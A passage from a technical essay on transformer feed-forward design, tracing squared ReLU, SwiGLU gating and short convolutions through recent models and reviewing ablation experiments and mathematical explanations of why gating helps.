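Two smaller projects also use squared ReLU. BitNet is a Microsoft model whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) says the model uses squared ReLU "instead of" SwiGLU, which could mean that Microsoft removed the gate or that it kept the gate and changed only its activation function. RWKV is a family of recurrent language models, and the code in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) applies squared ReLU without a gate. *HART* (2026) builds a time-series forecasting model from RWKV-7 blocks but replaces squared ReLU with SwiGLU, so squared ReLU isn't essential to the design.

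### Short convolutions

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows quickly with the length of the text. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet are recurrent layers that avoid this by compressing the earlier text into a state of fixed size. Hybrid models use mostly recurrent layers, with a few attention layers to look up exact details. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the subject of *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer.

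Gated DeltaNet builds on Mamba-2 and adds a short convolution and SiLU after the query, key and value steps, as *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) explains. With the four-token window of the Qwen3.5 design, the query for token t is

p_t = W_q x_t

q_t = normalize(SiLU(c₀ ⊙ p_t + c₁ ⊙ p_(t−1) + c₂ ⊙ p_(t−2) + c₃ ⊙ p_(t−3)))

where the vectors c₀ to c₃ hold the learned weights of the convolution, four for each channel. Keys go through the same steps, and values skip only the normalization. Primer's convolutions are in the same position and are also depthwise, but with a window of three tokens and no SiLU afterwards. The Qwen team's reason for the convolution is that it gives the layer information about neighbouring tokens before everything is compressed into the state.

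These models therefore also use Swish outside the feed-forward layer, without a gate. The original Gated DeltaNet layer also used Swish to gate its output, but the Qwen team replaced it there with a sigmoid and reports consistent improvements.

It is unclear whether any of this comes from Primer. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) credits Primer for convolutions after a transformer's query, key and value steps, but cites the Mamba and DeltaNet papers for convolutions in recurrent layers. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) adds short convolutions to queries and keys and credits Mamba and later work, without naming Primer. The Qwen report credits the Gated DeltaNet layer to the researchers who proposed it. People had also combined convolutions with attention before Primer, for example in Conformer (2020) and Lite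 Transformer (2020).

Independent discovery is plausible because the position seems to be a good one. *Convolution for Large Language Models* (2026) compared 17 places for a depthwise convolution in a transformer and found the lowest loss when it followed the query, key and value steps, where Primer's search had put it. Primer can therefore be credited with finding the position early, but not with being the source of the convolutions in Qwen or Nemotron.

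RWKV has a simpler relative of these convolutions. *RWKV* (2023) calls it token shift and mixes each token's vector with the previous one before computing anything from it:

μ ⊙ x_t + (1 − μ) ⊙ x_(t−1)

This is a depthwise convolution over two tokens, with weights that sum to one in each channel. If μ is 0.7 for a channel, that channel's output is 70% current token and 30% previous token.

### The models side by side

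A dash in the table means the source mentions no short convolution. Entries that rely on Ge, Li, Raschka or *ArchSpace* are second-hand, so they are weaker evidence than entries that rely on the makers' own reports.

| Model | Date | Feed-forward activation | Gated | Short convolution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 | Swish | Yes | – | Ge and colleagues |
| Llama | 2023 | Swish | Yes | – | Ge and colleagues |
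| Mistral models | Various | Swish | Yes | – | Sebastian Raschka |
| Gemma models | Various | GELU | Yes | – | Sebastian Raschka; Liu and colleagues for the gate |
| DeepSeek models | Various | Swish, clamped in 2026 | Yes | – | Li and colleagues |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | Squared ReLU | No | – | *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* |
| RWKV-7 | March 2025 | Squared ReLU | No | Token shift, 2 tokens | *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*; *HART* |
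| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | April 2025 | Squared ReLU | Unclear | – | *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* |
| Nemotron-H | April 2025 | Squared ReLU | No | In Mamba-2 layers | *Nemotron-H* |
| Nemotron Nano 2 | August 2025 | Squared ReLU | No | 4 tokens, in Mamba-2 layers | *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | Swish | Yes | – | Li and colleagues |
| GLM | 2025 | Swish | Yes | – | Li and colleagues |
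| gpt-oss | 2025 | Swish, clamped | Yes | – | Li and colleagues |
| OLMo 3 | 2025 | Swish | Yes | – | *ArchSpace* |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | Squared ReLU | No | In Mamba-2 layers | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | Swish | Yes | 4 tokens, in Gated DeltaNet layers | *ArchSpace* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Squared ReLU | No | In Mamba-2 layers | *Nemotron 3 Ultra*; *Training nGPT* |
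| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Probably Swish | Probably | In Gated DeltaNet layers | *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* |
| Nemotron 3.5 | October 2026 | Squared ReLU, inherited | No | In Mamba-2 layers | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |

The entry for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is an inference from the Qwen team's report that training stayed stable without clipping SwiGLU. That remark would make little sense if the model had no SwiGLU layers.

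The table leaves out the leading closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the feed-forward designs of their GPT, Claude and Gemini models, so outsiders don't know whether they use Swish, squared ReLU or something else. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma are weak evidence about those companies' closed models.

### What became of the Evolved Transformer

The best-known model built on the Evolved Transformer was Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) reports that Meena was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations and reached a perplexity of 10.2, against 10.7 for a plain Transformer. The team valued this gain because human judges more often found replies sensible and specific when they came from versions of Meena with lower perplexity.

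Meena is limited evidence that the Evolved Transformer appealed to anyone beyond its creators, because David So and Quoc Le, two of the three people who published the design, were also on the Meena team. Google had not released Meena by April 2020, when *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* compared a rival system with it, so other developers could not build on its weights.

None of the models in the table uses the Evolved Transformer's block, and no other prominent current model is known to. Most of the models in the table do use gating and Swish, which were also in that block, but both arrived through Shazeer's layer. The block also had convolutions, but the convolutions in current hybrids are much narrower.

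### The people between search and product

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le selected Swish from the functions the search program ranked, and Shazeer combined it with an existing gate to make SwiGLU. The team behind each model then had to decide whether to use SwiGLU or an alternative, and the Gemma team chose an alternative.

Squared ReLU reached released models in fewer steps and with fewer changes. David So and colleagues picked it out of the winning program, and NVIDIA's designers adopted it in the same ungated form the search had found. They did not adopt Primer as a whole. Nemotron's short convolutions are in its Mamba-2 layers, whereas Primer's were in ordinary attention.

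## Retraining experiments that test which parts help

Designers adopt SwiGLU's gate and Swish together, so its popularity does not show which part improves a model. Researchers can separate their effects by training models that differ in one part but have the same size, data and settings. Such experiments show whether a part helps and how much of the gain remains without it, but not why it helps.

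### The gate without Swish, and Swish without the gate

The main comparison of Swish with related gated functions is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021). A Google team rebuilt about 50 variants of the transformer in one codebase and trained them to fill in missing stretches of web text. The standard model had 223 million parameters, 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, and the team trained it for 524,288 steps. Shazeer had made a smaller comparison a year earlier, with the same task and almost the same model. Both studies narrowed the gated layers to keep the parameter count constant.

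The table gives the final loss on held-out text. The two training recipes differed, so losses are comparable only within an experiment.

| Activation function | Gated | Loss, Shazeer | Change from ReLU | Loss, Fedus and colleagues | Change from ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | 1.677 | – | 1.838 | – |
| GELU | No | 1.679 | +0.002 | 1.838 | 0.000 |
| Swish | No | 1.683 | +0.006 | 1.847 | +0.009 |
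| Sigmoid (the original gate) | Yes | 1.663 | −0.014 | 1.814 | −0.024 |
| None (bilinear) | Yes | 1.648 | −0.029 | 1.798 | −0.040 |
| ReLU | Yes | 1.645 | −0.032 | 1.803 | −0.035 |
| GELU | Yes | 1.633 | −0.044 | 1.792 | −0.046 |
| Swish | Yes | 1.636 | −0.041 | 1.789 | −0.049 |

Without a gate, Swish did slightly worse than ReLU in both experiments. Adding a gate lowered the loss with every activation function, and also with none. The gated layer with no activation function, called the bilinear layer, achieved about 80% of SwiGLU's gain over ReLU in the 2021 experiment and about 70% in Shazeer's. Most of SwiGLU's advantage over an ordinary layer therefore comes from multiplying two linear projections of the input, an idea devised by people rather than found by automated search.

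Using Swish instead of ReLU inside the gate lowered the loss by a further 0.014 in one experiment and 0.009 in the other. But GELU, which people designed by hand, did just as well. SwiGLU's loss was 0.003 lower than GeGLU's in 2021 and 0.003 higher in 2020. A designer could therefore have gotten nearly all of SwiGLU's benefit without using anything from the search.

Swish looks more valuable when compared with the original gated unit. Replacing that unit's sigmoid with Swish lowered the loss by 0.025 in 2021 and by 0.027 in Shazeer's test. However, deleting the sigmoid without replacing it achieved more than half of this improvement in both cases, so part of Swish's benefit came from removing the sigmoid.

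Each final loss comes from a single run, so the smallest differences in the table are unreliable. To estimate the noise, Fedus and colleagues trained every design five times for an eighth of the usual length. ReLU averaged 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and SwiGLU averaged 2.127, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The gap is about eleven times the larger deviation. Ungated Swish averaged 2.186, which is indistinguishable from ReLU, though in Shazeer's short runs Swish was very slightly ahead. SwiGLU beat ReGLU by 0.018, several times the noise, so using Swish inside the gate probably does help a little. The difference between SwiGLU and GeGLU was again only 0.003.

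The gains from gating mostly carried over to other tasks. Shazeer fine-tuned his models on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The average score was 72.8 with ReLU, 72.4 with Swish, 73.8 with the bilinear gate and 74.6 with SwiGLU. Earlier runs of the same model suggest a standard deviation of about 0.4. On GLUE, an older and easier set, ReGLU came first with 84.7, and SwiGLU scored 84.4. These scores support using a gate, but they don't reliably rank the activation functions inside it.

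Fedus and colleagues used the same training settings for almost every design, arguing that a useful change should not need special tuning. This could have put some designs at a disadvantage, so they checked one of them, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Trying 25 configurations lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the standard model's 2.182. They did not tune Swish this way, so their result shows only that Swish is no better than ReLU as a direct replacement. It may still be better with its own learning rate.

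The two experiments are also less independent than they look. Shazeer was an author of both, and both used Google's T5 code. The 2021 paper reports that the changes that helped tended to be small, to need more computing resources, or to have been first developed in the same codebase. SwiGLU was a small change developed there. A later test by other researchers is therefore useful, though less direct. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) describes a gated layer that uses masks to reduce the number of trained weights, and tries three activation functions in it. Swish trained fastest and finished slightly ahead of GELU, with ReLU a little behind, the same order as in the 2021 experiment.

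### Whole designs and scaling rules

The Evolved Transformer did badly in the comparison by Fedus and colleagues. With 217 million parameters, it reached a loss of 1.863, against 1.838 for the standard model, and completed about 12% fewer steps per second. Even on English–German translation, the task used in the search, it scored 26.58 BLEU against 26.62. After fine-tuning, it beat the standard model on SuperGLUE but scored 10.76 against 17.78 on XSum, which tests one-sentence summaries of news articles.

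A faulty reimplementation could explain such results. Fedus and colleagues asked the creators of 12 techniques to check the reimplementations, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct, but Fedus and colleagues do not name the six. The T5 codebase alone cannot be responsible, because So and colleagues used it to train the Evolved Transformer as a small language model with 38 million parameters, which reached a perplexity of 23.08, against 23.30 for a slightly smaller Transformer. The design may help less as models grow, as it did in its creators' own translation tests. Fedus and colleagues prefer the more general explanation that changes to the transformer often fail to carry over from one implementation and task to another.

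EfficientNet's scaling rule did produce accurate networks, but later work questioned whether its particular ratios were needed. Tan and Le had measured cost in arithmetic operations. Speed also depends on how many intermediate values a chip must move in and out of memory, and that number grows with depth, width and the square of the resolution. One step of the rule multiplies it by

1.2 × 1.1 × 1.15² ≈ 1.75

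for 1.92 times the arithmetic. In an ordinary convolutional network, widening alone can use the same additional arithmetic while multiplying the intermediate values by only √1.92, or about 1.39. After four steps, both approaches need 13.6 times the original arithmetic, but the rule creates 9.3 times as many intermediate values and widening creates 3.7 times as many.

In *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling* (2021), Dollár, Singh and Girshick found that many ways of dividing extra compute among depth, width and resolution gave similar accuracy but very different speeds. They recommended mainly widening the network and increasing depth and resolution less. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello and colleagues recommended adding depth where overfitting was a danger and width elsewhere, and raising resolution more slowly than EfficientNet does. With these changes and better training, ResNets, an older,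 hand-designed family, ran 1.7 to 2.7 times faster than EfficientNets on Google's chips at similar accuracy. Enlarging several dimensions together was still a sound idea, but EfficientNet's exact ratios were one of many acceptable choices and produced slow networks.

### Squared ReLU and short convolutions

Primer combined squared ReLU with short convolutions, so its overall score does not show how much each contributes. So and colleagues tested squared ReLU alone in Synthesizer, a transformer variant that replaces ordinary attention with learned patterns. Squared ReLU lowered perplexity on web text from 20.35 to 19.55 with the same amount of compute. They also argued that it gives better quality than gated layers such as SwiGLU.

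NVIDIA's results contradict the claim about quality. *Training nGPT* compares squared ReLU with SwiGLU in mixture-of-experts models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, keeping the numbers of parameters and operations equal. SwiGLU had the lower loss at all six sizes. Its training loss was 0.42% lower for the smallest model and 0.99% lower for the largest, and its validation loss was 0.38% and 0.82% lower, respectively.

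A difference of 1% is larger than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as computing increases. The paper estimates that loss is proportional to computing to the power −0.054, so lowering it by 1% takes

0.99^(−1/0.054) ≈ 1.20

times the computing. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower in practice, and the paper puts its net advantage at 15–20%. It recommends SwiGLU as the default for this kind of model, although NVIDIA's released Nemotron models use squared ReLU.

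The recommendation may not apply to those released models, because the models in the experiment keep their weight and activation vectors at length one, which affects the two functions differently. Doubling a positive input to squared ReLU quadruples the output, whereas Swish changes shape with scale and is almost linear for very small inputs. The paper also gives only one loss for each function at each size, so the noise is unknown, though SwiGLU would rarely come out ahead in all six comparisons by chance alone.

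A test on much smaller models gives only weak evidence for squared ReLU. Ge (2026), in *ParGLU*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 75 million parameters on about a billion tokens. Squared ReLU doesn't need SwiGLU's third matrix, so each expert had room for 384 neurons instead of 256. In one run each from the same random seed, squared ReLU reached a loss of 3.048 and SwiGLU 3.064. But that was the worst of three SwiGLU runs with different seeds, and the best reached 3.038, lower than squared ReLU's loss.

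Ge's main proposal is to divide each expert between the two designs. An even split lowered the average loss over three seeds by 0.020 at 75 million parameters and by 0.025 at 152 million, but did not help at 30 million. With the seed used for the single-run comparisons, the gain at 75 million parameters was 0.040, twice the three-seed average. Ge notes that, near zero, both parts behave roughly like products of two readings, but offers this only as a possible explanation and admits, "I still don't quite understand why something so simple actually works".

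Neither NVIDIA nor Ge tested plain ReLU, so the evidence that squaring improves it still comes from the Primer team. NVIDIA's experiment deserves more weight on the choice between squared ReLU and SwiGLU because its models were far larger and trained on at least 80 times as much text. Its results suggest that a separate gate matrix is worth having, at least in normalized models.

So and colleagues also tested the convolutions separately. In 35-million-parameter language models, adding only the convolutions lowered perplexity from 35.44 to 34.26, and adding squared ReLU as well lowered it to 33.53. Moving the convolution before the channel mixing, as in a depthwise separable convolution, gave 34.34. The difference from 34.26 is within the variation between runs, although this version needed more compute to match the ordinary Transformer. The comparison of positions in *Convolution for Large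 Language Models* independently supports Primer's placement.

Primer's advantage also depended on the type of model. All the gains above come from models that predict the next token. In the encoder–decoder set-up of Fedus and colleagues, Primer's two changes only matched So and colleagues' own stronger baseline, which already had SwiGLU. The SwiGLU model that Fedus and colleagues had trained reached a loss between the two. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences give no reason to prefer any of these designs. Primer was not consistently better than the baseline after fine-tuning either. Its decoder scored higher on SuperGLUE (76.7 against 75.7), lower on a question-answering test (24.9 against 25.9) and about the same on summaries.

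### Closing the gate's positive tail

Swish keeps growing as its input grows, so the gate has what Ge and colleagues call an "open positive tail". When both of a SwiGLU neuron's readings equal a large number x, its activation approaches x². *PowLU* (2026) links this growth to extreme values in pretraining and proposes a replacement function that performs about as well as SwiGLU.

Ge and colleagues tested whether language models need the tail at all. They kept the gated layer but replaced Swish with a curve called MemGLU. For a gate reading g, it is

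c₀ tanh(g) sech(g)

where sech(g) is 1/cosh(g) and c₀ is a fixed constant. Without the constant, the curve rises to 0.5 at g ≈ 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. At g = 3 it gives about 0.10, where Swish gives 2.86. The researchers set c₀ so that both gates produced outputs of the same typical size at the start of training.

The comparison of MemGLU with SwiGLU used models of 9 million and 30 million parameters, with three random seeds for each size. Every MemGLU model had a SwiGLU partner with the same initial weights and the same order of training data. At 9 million parameters, the average loss was 5.720 with MemGLU and 5.727 with SwiGLU. At 30 million, it was 3.558 with MemGLU and 3.554 with SwiGLU. Both differences are about 0.1%, with MemGLU slightly better at the smaller size and SwiGLU slightly better at the larger.

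The researchers then took the trained SwiGLU models and altered the gate's output wherever its reading was above 0.88, without any further training. The loss rose every time:

| Change to the gate's output above 0.88 | Added loss, 9 million parameters | Added loss, 30 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Held at 0.62, its value at 0.88 | 0.032 | 0.122 |
| Faded towards zero | 0.093 | 0.303 |
| Set to zero | 0.403 | 0.960 |

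Removing the tail from a trained model multiplies its perplexity by about 2.6 in the worst case, yet a model trained without the tail does nearly as well as one trained with it.

The likely reason is that training fits the weights to whatever curve the gate has. In the 30-million-parameter SwiGLU models, only 5% of gate readings were above 0.88, but they accounted for 55% of the total squared size of the neurons' activations. Later weights had adapted to these large values, so cutting the tail removed a signal that the rest of the network used before it could adjust. In the MemGLU models, which had carried their signal in other ways from the start, 4% of readings were above 0.88 and accounted for only 9% of the total.

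Ge and colleagues present this account as an inference from their measurements. They could have tested it more directly by training the altered SwiGLU models a little longer to see how quickly the loss recovered. The experiment also changes more than the positive tail, because the MemGLU gate is somewhat deeper than Swish on the negative side. At g = −0.88, it gives about −0.30 in the smaller models and −0.35 in the larger ones, while Swish gives −0.26. The models were also tiny, and the smaller ones ended training with a perplexity of about 300. MemGLU did worse than its partner on all three seeds at the larger size, but two sizes are too few to tell whether that deficit would grow.

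Even so, the MemGLU result limits what researchers can conclude from altering a finished network. If they switch off part of a trained model and its performance drops, they learn that this model came to depend on the part, but not that another model would need it to perform as well. The result also makes it harder to attribute SwiGLU's advantage to the unlimited growth of Swish, at least in models this small.

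## Mathematical explanations offered after adoption

Six years after Shazeer attributed the success of gated layers to "divine benevolence", *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* proposed a mathematical reason for it. Researchers have also offered mathematical accounts of Swish, squared ReLU and short convolutions, though some explain much more than others.

### Swish and GELU

Ramachandran and colleagues believed that four properties of Swish were advantages. Swish grows without limit for positive inputs, so its slope doesn't approach zero there as a sigmoid's does. It approaches zero for very negative inputs, which discards them and may discourage overfitting. It dips below zero for moderately negative inputs, which they thought made networks more expressive and improved gradient flow. It is also smooth.

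They supported the last two points with measurements. In the final convolutional layer of a trained ResNet-32, many of the inputs to Swish fell in the range of the dip. They also fed pairs of coordinates to random six-layer networks and mapped the output. The map had sharp edges with ReLU and gentle slopes with Swish, and they reasoned that a smooth output leads to a smooth loss, which is easier to minimise. However, the map is only indirect evidence, because it shows how the output varies with the input, whereas training changes the weights.

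ReLU shares the first two properties, and softplus has all of them except the dip. Softplus scored poorly on translation, possibly because it lacks the dip, but it also differs from Swish in other ways, such as giving 0.69 instead of 0 for an input of zero. The MemGLU experiment of Ge and colleagues suggests that the first property, unlimited growth, is not important, at least inside a gate, because their small models did about as well without it.

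A more formal argument for smoothness comes from studying how signals pass through a deep network before training. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau said in *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that their analysis gave Swish's good results a theoretical grounding. They developed the analysis further in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019).

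The analysis follows two inputs through an infinitely wide network with random weights and tracks the correlation c between their signals. If the weights are too small, c quickly approaches 1, and the last layer gives almost the same output for every input. If the weights are too large, even nearly identical inputs end up with very different signals. Deep networks train best at the boundary between these cases, called the "edge of chaos", where

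σ_w² × average of f′(z)² = 1

Here σ_w² sets the size of the weights, f′ is the slope of the activation function, and the average is over the normally distributed readings z. ReLU has a slope of 1 for half the readings and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/2 and σ_w² must be 2.

Even at the boundary, c slowly approaches 1 as the number of layers l grows:

ReLU: 1 − c ≈ 9π² / (2l²)

Smooth functions: 1 − c ≈ b / l

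The constant b depends on the activation function's slope and curvature and on the signal's strength. Doubling the depth reduces the difference between two inputs to a quarter with ReLU, but to half with a smooth function.

Hayou and colleagues tested this with 200-layer networks. On handwritten digits, ReLU reached 93.6% accuracy, tanh 97.2% and ELU 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, ReLU reached 37%, tanh 44% and ELU slightly more. The ranking agrees with the theory, but they did not test Swish, and their CIFAR-10 scores are far below those of practical image networks, which exceed 90%. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) trained 40-layer Swish networks at 21 points along the edge of chaos for Swish. Accuracy held up at all of them, but the experiment did not compare Swish with other functions.

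If the theory explained Swish's benefits, Swish's advantage over ReLU should grow with depth. The fully connected networks of Ramachandran and colleagues fit this pattern, since Swish outperformed ReLU only beyond 40 layers. But in the Tetris networks of Elfwing and colleagues, SiLU helped significantly only when there was a single hidden layer. In transformers with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, ungated Swish did slightly worse than ReLU. The theory may not apply to transformers, because it does not model attention or the normalization that keeps a transformer's signals at a steady size.

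It also gives no reason to prefer Swish to GELU, which is smooth too and has a dip of its own, down to about −0.17. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave a convenient approximation of GELU:

GELU(x) ≈ x sigmoid(1.702x)

This is Swish with β = 1.702. For an input of 2, it gives 1.936, while the exact GELU value is 1.954. Substituting y = 1.702x turns the right-hand side into y sigmoid(y) / 1.702, which is ordinary Swish with its input and output rescaled. A network can therefore closely approximate either function with the other by rescaling the weights on either side. That would explain why SwiGLU and GeGLU performed almost equally well in the retraining experiments, and it leaves little difference between the two functions for a theory of Swish to explain.

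### A kernel theory of gating

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* argues that gates make training faster. Its main tool is the neural tangent kernel. For a network f with weights θ and two inputs x and x′, the kernel is the dot product of two gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′)

It measures how much a small training step on x′ also changes the output for x. With n training examples, these numbers form an n × n matrix K. In an extremely wide network, the weights move so little during training that K stays almost constant, and its eigenvalues then determine how the error shrinks. Under gradient descent with learning rate η, each training step multiplies the part of the error along eigenvector i by

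1 − ηλ_i

where λ_i is the eigenvalue. Parts with large eigenvalues disappear quickly and parts with small ones linger. A higher learning rate would speed up the slow parts, but training becomes unstable if η is much larger than 1/λ_max. The number that matters is therefore the condition number κ = λ_max / λ_min. The paper uses the bound

loss after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × initial loss

At κ = 100, this guarantees a thousandfold reduction in the loss after 688 steps. At κ = 10, it takes 66.

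The paper compares two small networks that each produce a single number. One has an ungated ReLU layer with m neurons, and the other has a ReGLU layer of the same width. The inputs are n independent random vectors with d normally distributed entries each, n is larger than d + 1, and all weights start out random. If the layer is much wider than the input, the gated kernel is approximately

K_gated(x_i, x_j) ≈ K_ungated(x_i, x_j) × (x_i · x_j) / d

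The additional factor comes from the gated neuron's linear projection, p · x, which multiplies the ReLU output. For random weights p of variance 1/d, the average of (p · x_i)(p · x_j) is (x_i · x_j)/d. This is close to 1 when the two inputs are the same and close to 0 when they are unrelated, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The gate therefore leaves the diagonal of the matrix almost unchanged and shrinks everything else, so a training step for one example disturbs the others less. If two inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.2 and their gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.5, gating reduces the gradients' similarity to 0.1.

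Gating improves the condition number mainly by reducing the largest eigenvalue. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the gradients of any two examples partly agree, and this shared component produces an eigenvalue of about mn/2π. After multiplication by (x_i · x_j)/d, the off-diagonal entries are small and vary in sign, so the shared component mostly cancels. According to the main theorem, gating lowers the condition number from order n/d to order n/d². The appendix gives larger eigenvalues, which imply n and n/d instead, but in both versions gating lowers the condition number by a factor of order d.

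For example, when d = 100, m = 10,000 and n = 1,000, the appendix's formulas give the ungated layer a largest eigenvalue of about 1.6 million and a smallest of about 930, so its condition number is about 1,700. The gated layer's largest eigenvalue is at most about 47,000 and its smallest is at least as large as the ungated layer's, so its condition number is at most about 50.

The experiments support parts of this account. Computed eigenvalues of the two small networks closely matched the formulas. Gating also lowered the condition number in two models much closer to real use, GPT-2 and the image transformer ViT. When two-layer networks were trained, the ungated version improved faster at first, but the gated version later overtook it. The theory predicts this crossing because the ungated kernel has the larger λ_max, which speeds up the early steps, while the gated kernel has the larger λ_min,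 which matters late in training. The crossing appeared with ReLU, GELU and Swish, on both random data and handwritten digits. Raising the learning rate reduced the ungated network's early lead.

The paper also tested whether gates help models do better on new data than their training loss would suggest. It compared gated and ungated versions of GPT-2 and two image models at equal training loss and found no significant difference in the gap between training and test loss. Switching from plain gradient descent to the AdamW optimizer changed that gap more than gating did. These results support the view that gates mainly speed up training, though they cannot rule out a small effect on the gap.

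### Does the kernel theory carry over to language models?

Several of the theory's assumptions fail in a language model. Token vectors are not independent random vectors, and when two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the gate only halves the kernel entry. The approximation also drops a term that is d/m times the size of one it keeps. In Shazeer's gated layers d was 768 and m was 2,048, so the dropped term would be 37.5% as large. Large models also usually train on more tokens than they have weights. Their kernel then has eigenvalues of zero, so its condition number is not finite.

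The explanation also depends on the learning rate, because a smaller λ_max helps only by permitting larger steps. If both layers use the same learning rate, the gated layer can benefit only from a larger λ_min, and the theorem guarantees only that λ_min doesn't get smaller. The retraining experiments that found SwiGLU better than ReLU used the same training settings for both. They also used an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, which the theory doesn't cover.

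The theorem is about ReLU, but the same reasoning applies to ungated Swish. The largest eigenvalue grows with the square of the average output. For normally distributed inputs, that average is 0.40 for ReLU and 0.21 for Swish, so Swish's largest eigenvalue should be about a quarter of ReLU's, and its condition number should be lower too. Ungated Swish should therefore train faster than ReLU, but in transformers it did no better and ended up slightly worse. This is evidence that conditioning at the start of training does not determine a transformer's loss, or at least that other effects can outweigh it.

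A more direct test of the cause would be to subtract a constant from ReLU's output so that its average is zero, which would also remove the shared component. By the appendix's formulas, this would lower the condition number in the example above to about 50 without a gate. If the theory is right about the cause, this ungated layer should have much of the gated layer's speed.

### Other accounts of gating

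*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* cites *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a feed-forward layer as a memory. Each neuron stores a key vector, which it compares with the input, and a value, which is its out vector. The more the input resembles a key, the more of that key's value the layer retrieves. A gate can strengthen or weaken the retrieval by multiplying each neuron's response by another number that depends on the input.

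In some recurrent layers, gates are a way of forgetting, because numbers between 0 and 1 multiply together from token to token and old material fades. People often describe gates in general this way, but Zhong and colleagues point out that the gate in a feed-forward layer doesn't accumulate across tokens. They offer no other explanation of why it helps and encourage others to look for one, so their account is compatible with the kernel theory only because it leaves the question open.

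*Learning Less Is More* (2026) offers a competing explanation. According to the paper, pretraining suffers when attention in the upper layers specializes too early, while the features it relies on are still changing. In an ungated layer, an unfinished feature can pass through as soon as one set of weights responds to it. A gated layer multiplies the responses of two sets of weights, so both have to respond. If each response has reached a tenth of its eventual strength, their product is only about a hundredth of its eventual size, so the feature has little influence on attention in the layers above until both responses have settled.

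The paper supports this with an intervention that improves training in an ungated GELU model. The intervention helped less with SwiGLU, as expected if the gate already provided part of the same benefit. GeGLU reduced the benefit at least as much as SwiGLU did, so the paper attributes the effect to the multiplication and not to the activation function. In the kernel theory, too, the additional factor comes from the linear reading, whatever the gate's activation function. Neither account gives Swish a special role, which is consistent with the retraining experiments, where a gate without any activation function produced most of SwiGLU's gain.

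The two accounts disagree about how the multiplication helps. In the kernel theory, features hardly change during training, and the benefit appears even in a network without attention. In *Learning Less Is More*, features do change, and the benefit comes from delaying them and depends on attention in the layers above. Both can explain why a gated model starts slowly and finishes ahead, so crossing loss curves in a transformer do not favour either. The crossings in two-layer networks show that gating can help without attention, but not how much of its benefit in a language model is independent of attention. Researchers could test this by training gated and ungated transformers with attention held fixed. The delay account would be favoured if the gate's advantage mostly disappeared.

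### Squared ReLU as a gate with shared weights

The main theoretical argument for squared ReLU is its relationship to ReGLU. A ReGLU neuron with gate weights g and in weights u has the activation

max(0, g · x) × (u · x)

and this is squared ReLU when g and u are equal, because the two factors are then the same positive reading or the first is zero. So and colleagues concluded that squared ReLU captures the benefits of gated layers without the additional weights. They also noted that other effective activation functions contain higher powers of the input, such as the cubic term in a common approximation of GELU.

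The identity shows that a squared ReLU neuron is a restricted gated neuron. To see what the restriction removes, split the in weights into a multiple of the gate weights and a perpendicular remainder, u = a g + r. The ReGLU activation becomes

a max(0, g · x)² + max(0, g · x)(r · x)

Squared ReLU keeps only the first term. The second lets a neuron multiply two different features of the input, and its sign can vary from one input to the next. A squared ReLU layer can still do this, but it needs four neurons. For any two readings p and q,

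max(0, p + q)² + max(0, −p − q)² − max(0, p − q)² − max(0, q − p)² = 4pq

With p = 2 and q = 3, the left side is 25 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 24, which is 4 × 6. The four neurons use eight weight vectors in total, whereas a single gated neuron without an activation function uses three. This might help explain why SwiGLU did better than squared ReLU in NVIDIA's comparison, if trained layers need many such products, but the algebra alone doesn't establish whether they do.

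The identity doesn't explain why either function helps. At most, it could extend an explanation of gating to squared ReLU. The kernel theory doesn't carry over, because it assumes that the two readings start with independent random weights, while squared ReLU uses one reading twice. Squared ReLU's output is also never negative, so examples still share the component that makes ReLU's largest eigenvalue so large.

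The memory account gives a different perspective. Zhong and colleagues measure how much the other stored values interfere when an input matches one key exactly. With N random keys in d dimensions, the ratio of noise to signal is about N/(2d) for ReLU. They don't give a figure for squared ReLU, but the same calculation yields

3N / (2d²)

Squaring the ReLU makes retrieval far more precise. With 10,000 keys in 100 dimensions, the noise is 50 times as strong as the signal with ReLU and 1.5 times as strong with squared ReLU.

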